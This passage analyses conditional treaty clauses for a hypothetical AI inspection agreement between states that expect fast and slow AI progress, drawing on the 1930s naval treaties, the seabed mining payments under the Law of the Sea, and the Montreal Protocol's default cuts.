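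Hiding a lead is probably the greater danger. A state could keep its best system away from the testers, train it to do badly on the test, or divide a project among sites that each stay below the limit. The worked example gave the trigger a fixed chance of missing a real danger, but in practice that chance would be highest when a state was close to a decisive advantage and had most to gain from hiding it. Mutual inspection makes this worse, since a state with something to hide wants to keep the inspectors out.

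A treaty can reduce the problem by using several measurements that are hard to fake together, such as power use, chip purchases and test results. It can also treat a missed report or a refused test as meeting the trigger condition. Honest governments will sometimes miss reports, so this rule would cause more false alarms, and the state that expects slow AI progress would want a chance to correct the record before inspectors arrived.

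A state might stay below the trigger by slowing its AI research. This kind of delay is not cheating, and the state that expects fast progress should welcome it. The treaty fails only if the research continues but the measurements do not change.

### Refusal when the trigger fires

A state that gained from years of light inspection may decide not to admit the intrusive inspectors when they are due, because the treaty has already given it most of what it wanted and mainly obligations remain. *Honesty and Informal Agreements* points out that players who make an informal agreement must still play the game afterward, so they face the same choice about whether to keep their word.

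In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, 82% of players gave less than they had pledged when only the threshold was uncertain, and 75% did when the size of the loss was uncertain too. When players knew the threshold, 98% gave at least what they had pledged. Keeping their word was clearly in those players' interest when the time came to pay, and they were probably no more honest than the others.

In the worked example, suppose a state can either admit the intrusive inspectors or leave the treaty, and has not yet incurred any of the costs. It does better to admit them only if it now puts the chance that a covert gain would be decisive above 24%. The state that expects slow progress put that chance at 5% when it signed, so the trigger firing must be enough to raise its estimate that far. By Bayes' rule, that happens only if the trigger is more than six times as likely to fire when a covert gain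 would be decisive as when it would not.

A trigger that misses 10% of real dangers and has a false-alarm rate of 10% is nine times as likely to fire when there is a real danger as when there is none. An alarm would raise the slow-expecting state's estimate of the probability of danger from 5% to 32%, and the state would admit the inspectors. If the false-alarm rate were 30%, the estimate would rise only to 14%, and the state would rather leave the treaty. Yet it would have signed with any false-alarm rate up to about 48%, even though it would admit the inspectors only if the rate was below 15%. A fast-expecting state that worked this out would have less reason to sign.

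A more accurate trigger is the best remedy, if one exists. Otherwise, negotiators can penalize refusal more heavily or make compliance less burdensome. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest trade restrictions against countries that stay out of a climate treaty, and an AI treaty could impose them on a state that turned inspectors away. Inspection could also become stricter in steps, so that a single alarm never requires a state to make the full concession. Stationing inspectors in both countries from the start would help, because an alarm would then only widen their access.

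An early refusal to allow inspection still helps the state that expects fast AI progress, because it brings a hidden danger into the open while that state still has time to resume its own programme and catch up. A refusal is much worse for that state than an inspection, but better than continuing to trust a treaty that the rival is secretly breaking.

### Whether to write the contingency down

Specifying terms for one situation can make it harder to bargain about others. *More is Less* (Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart, 2013) gives the example of a nanny who earns $15 an hour. Her employers could add a fee of $30 an hour for evenings when they come home late. That would prevent arguments about lateness, but if they later asked her to work on a Saturday, she might expect $30 and they might expect to pay $15. They might do better to leave the fee out and discuss each case as it comes up.

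In their model, a person who gets less than they feel entitled to becomes aggrieved and keeps to the letter of the contract but not its spirit. Under an AI treaty, an aggrieved state might be slow to issue visas or insist on escorting inspectors everywhere. Suppose the treaty required intrusive inspection once AI did most of the research at any developer, and only light inspection in every case it did not mention. If thieves then stole a powerful model, one state might treat intrusive inspection as the treaty's normal response to danger, while the other might point out that the treaty did not mention theft.

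Parties benefit from leaving a contingency out only if the written version would be ambiguous, meaning that it would cover several different situations, and they have similar ideas of what would be reasonable without it. The clause about AI research might well be ambiguous, but states that disagree about takeoff are unlikely to agree on what would be reasonable in a crisis. They would probably gain more by writing the terms down, perhaps with a sentence saying that the clause sets no precedent for other cases.

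Negotiators may also leave out a contingent clause without good reason. Kray and colleagues ran two experiments that varied the relationship between negotiators and how accountable they were for the result. In the first, people negotiated and could include a contingent agreement, while the second used a written scenario. Both supported the prediction that contingent agreements are less likely when negotiators' concerns about the relationship and about accountability are out of balance. A diplomat who fears criticism at home, or who is anxious to keep the talks friendly, might therefore miss a useful clause. The experiments are weaker evidence for treaties, because many officials may review a treaty before anyone signs it.

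### Agreeing for incompatible reasons

If both states sign because each expects the future to favour it, at least one of them is wrong. Economists usually accept the Pareto principle, under which society should prefer one option to another if everyone does. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, objects that this ignores people's reasons. When people agree on what to do but not on why, he calls their agreement "spurious unanimity" and gives it no moral weight. An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, illustrates the idea with two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident, an agreement that is hardly a reason to think the war a good idea.

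In Mongin's view, each side may have reasoned well from its own beliefs, but those beliefs cannot all be true.

Gilboa and colleagues use a less strict standard. If one person prefers apples and another prefers bananas, both gain by swapping fruit, and neither is mistaken. Egypt and Israel's agreement over the Sinai is closer to this kind of trade, because it rested on different priorities. A bet on the price of oil instead depends on different forecasts. Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, and Bill thinks there is a one-third chance. Each expects to profit from the bet, but no single estimate of the odds would let both expect a profit.

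Gilboa and colleagues accept some deals between people who disagree. In another of their examples, Agnes thinks her start-up has a 90% chance of success, but she won't risk $1 million of her own money. Barry puts the chance at 30%, but he can afford the risk and will invest for half the profit. The disagreement doesn't matter here, because both would still want the deal if Barry shared Agnes's optimism. Under their test, everyone must prefer the deal, and there must be at least one belief that they could all share and still prefer it.

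Jessie's bonus contract fails the test when the club's limit is $2 million, because the deal depends on her and the club disagreeing about the chance of a title. She would take it over her other offer only if she thought the chance was above 57.5%, and the club would agree only if it thought the chance was below 50%.

The conditional inspection clause passes even if its trigger is faulty, unlike the perfect one in the worked example. The two states face the same costs, so if both would sign at their own estimates, both would also prefer the treaty at any shared estimate between 5% and 40%. They disagree about how likely the danger is, but the treaty reduces a danger that threatens them both.

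Other terms might not pass so easily. In the earlier deal, the slow-expecting state admits intrusive inspectors at once and receives compensation if no takeoff comes. If the compensation were 6, both states would gain only if their shared estimate was above about 39%. A side payment tied to the date of takeoff but not to inspection would be an ordinary bet and would fail.

Passing the test provides only modest support for a treaty, because it shows that some shared belief would justify the treaty, not that the belief is true. Mongin would still deny that two states' signatures prove the treaty good if they signed for different reasons. The case for it would have to rest on how inspection affects the danger. However, Gilboa and Samuelson argue in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that the test may be too narrow for people who cannot put reliable odds on events, and governments trying to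 forecast AI are surely in that position.

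## Naval treaties that loosened if a rival built larger ships, 1930 to 1938

In the 1930s the United States, Britain and France agreed to limit the size of their battleships while Japan refused to say what it was building. They could agree because the limits would loosen if countries outside the agreement exceeded them. The limit on gun size loosened in 1937 and the limit on ship size in 1938. The AI clause in the worked example would tighten inspection rather than loosen limits, but the naval treaties show how governments behave when a trigger depends on something they cannot see.

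### Article 21 of the 1930 treaty

Five powers signed the London Naval Treaty of 1930, but only the United States, Britain and Japan accepted Part III, which capped the total tonnage of their cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Britain had the most reason to worry about France and Italy staying out, because both had fleets close to its Mediterranean shipping routes.

Article 21 of the 1930 London Naval Treaty allowed Britain, the United States or Japan to exceed its tonnage limits if new building by a country not bound by them had "materially affected" its security needs "in the opinion of that Party". It had to tell the other two how much it would add, in which types of ship, and why. They could then add to the same types in proportion. The quotations are from the official print held by the National Library of New Zealand.

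The state that wanted more ships decided for itself whether it needed them, and nobody could veto its decision. A worried government therefore ran almost no risk of being barred from responding to a real threat. A government could also easily have invented a threat, but the other parties' right to a proportionate increase discouraged this. If Britain added cruisers to keep up with Italy, Japan could add cruisers too.

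The three powers used the article. The State Department's *Retention of naval tonnage by the United States, the United Kingdom* lists correspondence from 1936 about tonnage that all three kept under Articles 17 and 21.

### The conditional terms of 1936

Japan demanded the same upper limit as the United States and Britain, which an escape clause would not give it. The Washington Treaty of 1922 had allowed Japan three tons of battleship for every five allowed to each of them. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty, and in January 1936 it withdrew from the London conference called to negotiate a replacement.

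The treaty that the United States, Britain and France signed in London in March 1936 replaced the caps on each navy's total tonnage with limits on individual ships. Diplomats called this qualitative limitation, as opposed to quantitative limits on how many ships a navy could have. Norman Davis, who had led the American delegation, told the Senate that the loss of the tonnage caps and the absence of Japan and Italy were regrettable but unavoidable (Davis 1936, *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis*).

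The treaty limited battleships to 35,000 tons and their guns to a calibre of 14 inches (NavWeaps, *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*). Several articles covered what would happen if other countries did not cooperate. The table compares the main ones with Article 21.

| Clause | Trigger | Who decides | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 21 (1930) | An outsider's new ships affect a party's security | That party | It may exceed its tonnage caps, and the others may add in proportion |
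| Article 4 (1936) | Any party to the Washington Treaty has not accepted 14-inch guns by 1 April 1937 | Nobody needs to | The limit becomes 16 inches for everyone |
| Article 25 (1936) | An outsider authorises, builds or acquires a ship over the limits | Each party | After three months for consultation, every party may exceed the limits until the treaty ends |
| Article 26 (1936) | Some other change of circumstances affects a party's security | That party | After three months for consultation, every party may depart from its building programme for that year |

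Article 25 was drafted more carefully than Article 21. A party could no longer act on its opinion alone, because the article required an actual ship, or at least a decision to build one. The party also had to give notice and then spend three months seeking an agreement that would keep departures from the treaty as small as possible. If the talks failed, every party was free to depart from the treaty.

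### The gun limit lapses

By January 1937 Japan seemed to be the only important naval power still resisting a 14-inch limit on guns. According to the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)*, Britain planned to tell Tokyo that the United States, France, Italy, Germany, the Soviet Union and several smaller naval powers had all agreed to the limit, with an exception for two Soviet ships. Japan first answered that it opposed a qualitative limit without a quantitative one, as U.S. Secretary of State Hull reported in *The Secretary of State to the Minister in Switzerland (Wilson)* (1937). At the end of March it refused outright, according to the Evening Post's *NAVAL INTENTIONS* (1937).

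The gun limit then rose to 16 inches because Japan had not accepted the lower limit by a fixed date. Nobody had to show that Japan was making larger guns or intended to, so the clause was almost impossible to dispute. It also let one country outside the treaty loosen the limit for all the members by declining to agree.

Washington tried once more to save the lower limit, asking Britain, France, Italy and Japan in the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham)* whether they would keep to 14 inches anyway. The United States had two battleships under construction and had to choose their guns soon. It eventually chose 16-inch guns. Britain had laid down its first new battleships in January, before the trigger date, and kept the 14-inch guns it had designed them for. A right to loosen a limit is less useful to a state that must commit to a design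 before it knows whether the right will exist.

### A request for assurances

Reports that Japan was building oversized battleships multiplied during the following winter. On 5 February 1938 the American, British and French ambassadors in Tokyo delivered parallel notes stating that, without explicit assurances from Japan, the reports "must be deemed to be authentic", as quoted by ibiblio. Two days later the British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, told the House of Commons that the three powers would resume their liberty of action unless Japan gave such assurances, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 07 February 1938 vol 331 cc646-8* (1938). The three governments would apparently have accepted a written denial, as their notes did not ask for a visit to a shipyard.

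Japan refused on 12 February, eight days before the deadline. *DETAILS REFUSED*, a report in New Zealand's newspaper archive Papers Past, gives Japan's reasons. Japan argued that limits on the size of ships would only push countries to build more of them, and that a country with a smaller navy than Britain or the United States could not risk disclosing its plans. It offered to discuss limits on the number of ships. It also saw no logic in assuming that a country that kept its plans secret must be building ships over the limit.

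That last objection has some force. A refusal is evidence of a violation only if a violator is more likely to refuse than a country that is complying, and Japan had refused this kind of disclosure for years. Well before the notes, a telegram from Tokyo (published by the State Department) reported that the Japanese navy intended to keep its construction secret. Most of the evidence that Japan was building oversized ships was in the earlier reports. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the three powers already thought it 60% likely that Japan was building such ships. If Japan would refuse to answer 95% of the time when it was and 80% of the time when it was not, the refusal should have raised their estimate only to 64%.

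The request also put more pressure on an honest government than on a dishonest one. Two days before the reply, the Japanese spokesman Noda complained that an answer would bind Japan to limits on ship size, while silence would give others a pretext to expand, according to Papers Past. He did not mention that Japan could lie, and the trigger worked partly because Japan preferred to say nothing. A false assurance would have been risky, since a battleship is hard to hide once it is afloat, but it might have delayed the other powers by a year or more.

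### How a refusal replaced proof

The refusal left the Americans with a legal problem. They could use Article 25 only if Japan had authorised, built or acquired an oversized ship, and they could not prove that it had. *Memorandum by the Chief of the Division of European Affairs (Moffat)* records the dispute inside the American government. The Navy wanted to use Article 25. Davis thought the United States could not certify that Japan had done any of those things, and preferred Article 26, which required only a change of circumstances. But Moffat noted that Article 26 covered only the current year's building programme, while Article 25 would lift the limits on ships and guns for the rest of the treaty's life.

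Hull (1938) sided with Davis at first in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*. On 8 March he wrote that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of an oversized ship, although Japan's refusal to give information definitely affected American security. About a week later he still thought Article 26 legally safer but agreed to use Article 25 if the other parties would. In *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, Hull suggested that the notice say Japan's refusal "leaves no alternative" but to accept the reports.

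Britain and the United States gave formal notice at the end of March. The British text, in Papers Past's *NAVY STRENGTH*, cited the reports of oversized ships and Japan's refusal to give assurances. The three governments had set Japan a deadline and announced in advance how they would interpret silence. Article 25 does not mention refusals, but when Japan refused, they accepted its refusal in place of proof that their suspicion was correct.

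It helped that no party to the treaty objected. Each party judged for itself whether the condition had been met, and Japan had no standing to argue that it had not, because Japan had never signed. If two states limited each other, the accused state would be a party, with a say in how to read the treaty. Any rule that refusal counts as a trigger would therefore have to be in the text from the start, including in an AI treaty.

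### The bargain over 45,000 tons

The three months of consultation produced a new limit, but only narrowly. The United States at first wanted no limit. *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy) to the Secretary of State* describes a meeting on 12 April at which the French said that without one, the other continental navies would build larger battleships, and perhaps larger ships of smaller types too. The British argued that even a high limit was better than none. They also had to consider their own naval agreements with Germany and the Soviet Union, which contained similar limits and would have to change too.

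In May the Americans offered to accept a limit of 45,000 tons, with guns still limited to 16 inches. When the British pressed for less, Hull told his ambassador to offer them either that figure or complete freedom for each power. He could do this because Article 25 gave each power complete freedom if the talks failed. This default favoured whichever party wanted the largest ships, and the others had to settle for the lowest limit it would accept.

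The three powers signed a protocol limiting battleships to 45,000 tons on 30 June, and Britain signed a similar one with Germany the same day. Duff Cooper, the minister in charge of the Royal Navy, told the Commons that the limit was higher than Britain had wanted but the lowest on which everyone could agree, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 30 June 1938 vol 337 cc2130-2* (1938). Britain announced that it would keep its own battleships below 40,000 tons for the present and hoped that the other European navies would do the same. A commentary in the Wairarapa Times-Age's *NAVAL EXPANSION* (1938) had already argued that Britain had no reason to match larger American battleships, since war between the two countries was inconceivable.

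The new limit lasted little more than a year. After war began in Europe, several parties suspended the treaty, and the United States followed on 2 October 1939.

### What the powers did not know about Yamato

The suspicion was correct. Japan had laid down the battleship *Yamato* in November 1937, three months before the notes. It displaced roughly 63,000 tons by the treaty's measure, 80% over the 35,000-ton limit, and carried 18.1-inch guns. Japan began a sister ship, *Musashi*, in March 1938.

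The other powers had heard much smaller figures. A British member of parliament asked Eden about ships of 43,000 tons, and Time reported that the three governments had heard of 46,000. The real ship was more than a third larger than the higher figure. The new limit, which the Americans had called the lowest they could accept, still held the treaty powers to ships of 45,000 tons with 16-inch guns. They might have asked for a higher limit if they had known the ship's real size.

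A state's refusal to answer can show that it is hiding something, but not how much. This is a bigger problem when the parties have to agree on a new limit, as they did here, than when each navy is simply allowed to decide for itself how much to build.

The powers could also survive the mistake because battleships take years to build. *Yamato* did not enter service until December 1941, nearly four years after the powers sent their notes. The trigger fired late and gave a poor picture of the danger, but it still left a long warning time.

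One correct alarm does not establish how reliable the trigger was. If Japan had been building 35,000-ton ships and kept silent on principle, the notes, the refusal and the notices could all have been the same. The other powers would then have built larger and more expensive battleships because of a false alarm, and Japan might have decided to match them. Its reply had warned that it would have to change its own plans if the others built more.

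### Whether the clauses helped states to sign

The best evidence that escape clauses helped states reach agreement is in the 1936 London Naval Treaty itself. The treaty was to last nearly seven years, until the end of 1942, and had no general right of withdrawal. Without Article 25, a signatory at peace would have had to keep its battleships to 35,000 tons whatever Japan built. It is hard to imagine the American navy or the Senate accepting that. At the April meeting, the British admiral Lord Chatfield said the American delegation had supplied the wording of Article 25. The United States also always described its acceptance of 14-inch guns as conditional on the other naval powers.

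It is still an inference that the clauses made signing easier. None of these documents shows a government saying it would have refused to sign without them, and the three signatories had other reasons to agree, including the cost of larger ships. Article 29 also made signing easier by providing that nothing in the treaty set a precedent, so a government could concede a point without fearing that it would have to concede it again in the next negotiation.

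The clauses did not help bring in Japan, the state whose signature mattered most. Japan objected to its rank among navies, and a promise to loosen the limits if any state exceeded them did not address that. Like China's objection to three-way nuclear talks, Japan's was about fairness rather than a different forecast.

The United States, Britain and France may have disagreed about what Japan would do, but all three would lose if it built larger ships, and all three would then want to respond. Article 25 of the 1936 London Naval Treaty was therefore closer to insurance against an outsider than to a bargain between rivals betting on different forecasts, such as a state that expects fast AI progress and one that expects slow progress. This makes it weaker evidence that a conditional clause can reconcile such rivals.

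### Releasing limits is easier than opening shipyards

Article 25 was also easy to carry out. Once the three months were over, a party that wanted a larger ship could order one without help from Japan or even its own allies. Inspections, by contrast, would have required Japan's consent.

The 1936 treaty had no inspectors, but it required its parties to declare their building programmes to each other every year and to send the details of each ship at least four months before laying its keel. Japan was not a party, so it neither sent nor received this information. Invoking Article 25 allowed the powers to build larger ships but gave them no new way to find out what Japan was building.

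The parties also gave up some advance notice of one another's new ships. Once a party was free to depart from the limits under Article 25, it still had to send the details of a ship before laying the keel, but it no longer had to wait four months in between.

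## Payments for seabed mining that rise with profit

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea is closer to the bargain in the worked example than the naval clauses, which protected three cooperating powers against an outsider. The convention's financial terms had to satisfy governments that were on opposite sides of the payments and disagreed about how profitable seabed mining would be, since the industry did not yet exist. They agreed that a mining company would pay more if its mine turned out to be more profitable.

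Parts of the deep ocean floor are covered with nodules, lumps of rock that contain manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt. According to the United Nations' *Mineral resources*, Malta's ambassador to the UN, Arvid Pardo, proposed in 1967 that the seabed beyond national limits should be the common heritage of humankind. A conference on the law of the sea met from 1973 to 1982 and agreed to set up an International Seabed Authority that would license mining and collect payments for the benefit of all countries. Delegates then had to decide how large the payments should be.

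### Who expected what

India wanted mining companies to pay a fee and the United States refused, according to LitCharts' *Law of the Sea Conference*, a study guide to the negotiation handbook *Getting to Yes*. The guide gives no profit forecast for either country, but delegates did disagree about profits. In an early conference record held by the CIA, one delegate said that experts at a recent seminar thought nodule mining might be less profitable than others had claimed, and that the published forecasts rested on uncertain assumptions.

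India stood to share in the payments and American companies would have had to make them, so each government had reason to take the position it did, whatever profits it expected. India may have expected rich mines and the United States poor ones, but their positions alone don't show it. A government that wants a high fee also has reason to overstate the likely profits.

In *Negotiating the Law of the Sea* (1984), Sebenius nevertheless treats differing expectations as a large part of why the delegations could agree. He thinks their differences in values and in attitudes to time and risk also made agreement possible.

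### A model that both sides used

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) began work on a cost model of seabed mining in 1975 and published it in 1978. The mining companies kept their data private, so the researchers estimated the cost of each part of the operation from similar equipment in other industries. Caitlyn Antrim, who helped develop the model, described its results at a workshop recorded in the International Seabed Authority's *Polymetallic Nodule Mining Technology*. In the model, a mine that raised 3 million tons of nodules a year would earn an annual return of about 18%, or half that if metal prices were 25% lower. Delegates who accepted all of MIT's engineering could therefore still disagree about whether a mine would be lucrative if they expected different metal prices.

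The team first presented the model at a seminar for delegates, who later used it to work out the payments. It gave them six possible outcomes, depending on how fast they thought metal prices would rise and whether they thought MIT had set the costs too high or too low. A delegate could pick the outcome that matched their beliefs and see how a proposed payment would affect the mine.

A US government agency had funded the model, which might have made other delegations suspicious. But in *The computer as mediator* (1981), Sebenius argues that a model that seems independent and credible lets negotiators change position without appearing to give in to an opponent. He adds that such a model may be useless when their basic values clash.

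The model probably settled part of the dispute by bringing the forecasts closer together, rather than by letting each side keep its own. In a report published by the United Nations (1978), Tommy Koh of Singapore, who chaired the negotiating group on finance, said the conference's financial experts broadly agreed on their assumptions and on the types of payment. He called the contract terms by far the hardest of the group's three tasks. His draft proposed a different share of profits for each of eight levels of profitability, but left every rate blank.

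### The terms of Article 13

The final terms are in Article 13 of the Convention's Annex III. A company would pay $500,000 to apply for a contract and then $1 million a year, even before it had mined anything. Once commercial production began, it would pay either the $1 million or a *production charge*, a percentage of the market value of its metals, whichever was greater.

Within a year of starting production, the company had to choose between two systems:

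- **Production charge alone.** It would pay 5% for the first ten years and 12% after that.
- **Lower charge plus a share of profit.** It would pay 2% at first and 4% later, plus a share of its net proceeds. These are its revenue minus its operating costs and, for the first ten years, a tenth of what it had spent on developing the mine.

The Authority could claim a share only of the proceeds from mining, not from transporting or processing the nodules. For a company that produced nickel, copper and cobalt, the mining proceeds had to be at least 25% of the total. The Authority's share depended on the company's return on its mining investment that year.

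| Return on investment | Share before development costs are recovered | Share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 35% | 40% |
| 10% to 20% | 42.5% | 50% |
| Above 20% | 50% | 70% |

Each rate applied only to the proceeds within its band, as with income tax. The higher rates and the 4% charge began the year after the company had recovered its development costs with 10% interest. If the 4% charge pushed the return below 15% in any year, the charge fell back to 2%.

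### Two mines

Suppose two mines each cost $1,200 million to develop, including $300 million for the mining itself, and $220 million a year to run. The low-profit mine sells $420 million of metal a year, and the high-profit mine sells $700 million. The total costs and the low-profit mine's sales are close to MIT's estimates in a 1984 version of its model. The table shows what each mine would pay in its first year of production, in millions of dollars.

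| | Low-profit mine | High-profit mine |
|---|---|---|
| Metal sales | 420 | 700 |
| Operating costs | 220 | 220 |
| A tenth of development costs | 120 | 120 |
| Production charge at 2% | 8.4 | 14 |
| Net proceeds | 71.6 | 346 |
| Proceeds from mining (25%) | 17.9 | 86.5 |
| Return on mining investment | 6% | 29% |
| Authority's share of proceeds | 6.3 | 36.5 |
| **Total: lower charge plus share** | **14.7** | **50.5** |
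| **Total: production charge alone (5%)** | **21** | **35** |

For the high-profit mine, the Authority takes 35% of the first $30 million of mining proceeds, 42.5% of the next $30 million and 50% of the remaining $26.5 million.

A fixed payment would have been much harder to agree on. A fee of $40 million a year would take half of the low-profit mine's $80 million profit, but only a ninth of the high-profit mine's $360 million. With a profit share, a delegation that saw an 80% chance of the high-profit mine would expect the Authority to receive about $43 million in the first year, while one that saw a 20% chance would expect its companies to pay about $22 million. Both delegations could therefore be satisfied signing the same text.

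The company's right to choose weakens this. If sales and costs stayed the same for 20 years, and all the development costs fell in the year before production started, a company with the high-profit mine would pay less every year under the production charge alone, while one with the low-profit mine would pay less under the profit share. A company that knew it had a high-profit mine would therefore choose the production charge and pay $1,190 million over the 20 years instead of about $1,550 million. It would be like the builder who collects a bonus for a date he was always sure to meet. But a real company would have to choose before it knew future metal prices, and one that feared a fall might take the profit share as insurance.

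### Measuring profit

Profit is also harder to check than sales. In *Financial Arrangements*, Pal, who was secretary of Koh's negotiating group, compares the production charge to an ordinary royalty, which a company owes on its gross revenue whatever its costs. To collect a share of profit, the Authority would have to examine the company's accounts. A company might sell its metal cheaply to a subsidiary to make its profit look smaller, so Article 13 let the Authority substitute a market price. The article also required audits by independent accountants whom the Authority accepted.

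The bands gave the two sides little reason to argue over whether a return was 9.9% or 10.1%, but the switch to the higher rates was more abrupt. In the example, the high-profit mine recovers its development costs in its fourth year, and its payment rises from $50.5 million to $71.1 million in the fifth. The company would have a good reason to exaggerate its costs to delay the switch. Tightening AI inspection in steps would also leave states less to argue over at each threshold, although giving partial access to a secret laboratory is harder than paying part of a fee.

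The conference used the same approach to limit how much nickel seabed mines could produce. The 1978 draft set a ceiling based on the trend in world nickel consumption. The Authority would recalculate that trend from the latest 15 years of data, so delegates did not have to agree in advance on how fast demand would grow. Seabed mines could supply all the growth from the five years before mining began, and 60% of the growth after that. If consumption rose by 100,000 tonnes in those five years and by another 100,000 tonnes later, the ceiling would be 160,000 tonnes.

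### The United States stays out

In March 1981, a week before the session that was meant to finish the treaty, the new Reagan administration said it wanted to review the whole text. It then dismissed its acting chief negotiator, George Aldrich, and eight others, according to Multinational Monitor's *Law of the Sea* (1981). The conference adopted the Convention on 30 April 1982 by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against it, according to Multinational Monitor's *Law of the Sea "No" From U.S. Burns U.N* (1982).

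*The Law of the Sea Treaty*, a paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, reports that critics wanted to protect sensitive technology and thought the Convention violated free-market principles and favoured poor and Socialist-bloc countries. These were the main American objections, and they had little to do with profit forecasts. The Convention required companies to license their mining technology, on fair commercial terms, to a mining enterprise run by the Authority if the enterprise could not buy an equivalent elsewhere. A profit share would not address a government's objections to handing over technology or to the enterprise itself.

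The International Seabed Authority similarly says, in its own account of the seabed rules, that the United States, Germany, Britain and other industrial countries rejected the Convention mainly because philosophical and ideological disagreements about the seabed regime remained unresolved. Sebenius had warned that a model might not help in this kind of clash.

### New terms, and still no mines

A 1994 agreement revised the seabed rules, but the United States still did not join. The agreement cancelled paragraphs 3 to 10 of Article 13, which contained the annual fee, the production charges and the profit shares. ChanRobles Virtual Law Library's *Financial Terms of Contracts* prints the principles that replaced them. Payments must be fair to both sides, fall within the range of payments for mining on land, and not be complicated. A company with an existing contract can refuse later changes.

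The cancellation suggests that the financial bargain was weaker than it had looked. If every government had been happy with Article 13, the negotiators could have kept it and changed only the rules on technology and the enterprise. The demand for simplicity seems to be a criticism of the old terms, which take several steps to apply even to a hypothetical mine.

Designers have since returned to similar systems. In *Making the Most of Deep Seabed Mineral Resources*, a working paper for the International Seabed Authority, Brown (2014) suggested a royalty of roughly 2% to 4% plus a share of profit, much like the second system in Article 13. In *Development of an Economic Model* (2019), Roth, Field and colleagues at MIT built a model for comparing payment systems. A later briefing note by the Authority discussed raising the royalty or starting a profit share after about five years, when a mine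 was expected to break even. It also mentioned other possible triggers based on financial performance.

According to Greenpeace (2026), which campaigns against the industry, the Authority had not adopted rules for commercial mining or approved any contract for it by February 2026. The United States might still license mining under its own law. For an illustrative calculation in 1978, technical experts at the conference assumed that nodules would supply 750,000 tonnes of nickel in 2000, more than a third of world consumption, but the seabed supplied none. Metal prices fell in real terms for two decades or more after about 1980, and the return was about 7% in several later cost models, well below MIT's original estimate of 18%. So far, the delegates who expected low profits have been more accurate.

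No company has ever paid a production charge or a share of profit under Article 13, so nobody knows whether the audits would have worked or whether companies with rich mines would have paid what they owed. The case is good evidence that conditional terms can help governments with different expectations agree on a text, but almost no evidence about what happens when the condition is met. It also shows that governments may rewrite a conditional term long before it takes effect. A state that expects slow AI progress might sign an inspection clause partly because it expects to have decades to renegotiate it, while a state that expects fast progress would worry less about revisions because it expects the trigger to come first.

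## The Montreal Protocol's cuts that took effect unless states voted against them

Unlike the seabed terms, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, shows how governments acted once they had more evidence. Its parties scheduled a deep cut in certain chemicals for 1998 and kept the right to cancel it by a vote. By 1990, new evidence had led them to agree to phase out the chemicals completely instead.

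The chemicals were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, foam and aerosol sprays, and halons, used in fire extinguishers. High in the atmosphere, ultraviolet light breaks these compounds apart, and the fragments destroy ozone, the gas that keeps much of that light from reaching the ground. More ultraviolet light causes more skin cancer. CFCs stay in the air for 75 to 100 years, so if governments wait to see the damage before they act, it will continue for decades.

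### What governments believed and wanted

Measurements of stratospheric ozone still conflicted in May 1987, according to the Reagan Library's *05/20/1987 (2:00pm) Domestic Policy Council Meeting re Stratospheric Ozone* (1987), a file of White House papers. Ground instruments in use since 1960 showed no trend. Satellites and a smaller group of stations showed a decline, mostly since 1981, but a drifting sensor or a volcanic eruption might have explained it. Some experts saw no obvious human effect, while others saw a loss two or three times as large as theory predicted.

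Scientists had also discovered in 1985 that the ozone above Antarctica thinned each spring, and the loss had by then reached 40% to 50%. No model had predicted this hole, and its cause was still unknown. Lee Thomas, who ran the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), wrote in draft testimony that American decisions so far did not assume that CFCs had caused it, according to the Reagan Library's *330* (1987). The hole probably influenced governments anyway. The chemist Sherwood Rowland said in the Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer* that "the hole changed everything" because it got governments to believe there was a problem.

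The United States wanted a freeze followed by cuts of up to 95%, with regular reviews of the science. It also had American companies to consider. A court had ordered the EPA to propose by December 1987 whether to restrict CFCs further at home, so without a treaty those companies might face limits that their foreign competitors did not.

Benedick (2005), the former chief American negotiator, testified to the Senate that the European Community was the main opponent of controls. He recalled that governments in Europe, Japan and the Soviet Union insisted that alternatives to CFCs did not exist, cost too much or would not work. In December 1986 the Community, with Japan's support, asked to postpone the next round of talks until April, and the Soviet Union wanted to wait until after a UN meeting in June, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in France to Multiple Recipients*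 (1986). All three at first wanted the treaty to cover only two kinds of CFC. The Soviet Union was also building new CFC plants.

By April the Community, the main opponent of controls, had changed its position and was willing to let a cut take effect by default. The State Department's *U.S. Position Paper UNEP Ozone Layer Protocol Negotiations Third Session* (1987) gives its opening offer as a 20% cut within six years, which would go ahead unless two-thirds of the parties voted to change it. This may have been a small concession. The United States had already banned most CFC aerosols, but many other countries still allowed them and could easily reduce their CFC use by giving them up.

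### An earlier date or a stronger default

Negotiators found it harder to agree on a further cut of 30%. On 30 April 1987 the chairman of the talks offered two versions. The cut would take effect either six years after the treaty entered into force if a majority of the parties voted for it, or eight years after unless two-thirds voted against it. Governments that worried most about ozone had to choose between an earlier date and a cut that would happen by default.

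Under the six-year version, the cut needed the support of more than half of the parties voting. Under the eight-year version, just over a third could keep the cut, because blocking it took two-thirds. The choice of default therefore mattered only if support was between a third and a half, or if the parties never held a vote.

The American government argued about this for weeks. In a June memo to President Reagan, the Domestic Policy Council, a cabinet committee, listed the views of eleven agencies. Only the EPA and the State Department wanted the cut to be automatic. Six wanted it to depend on a majority vote in favour, and three did not want to schedule it.

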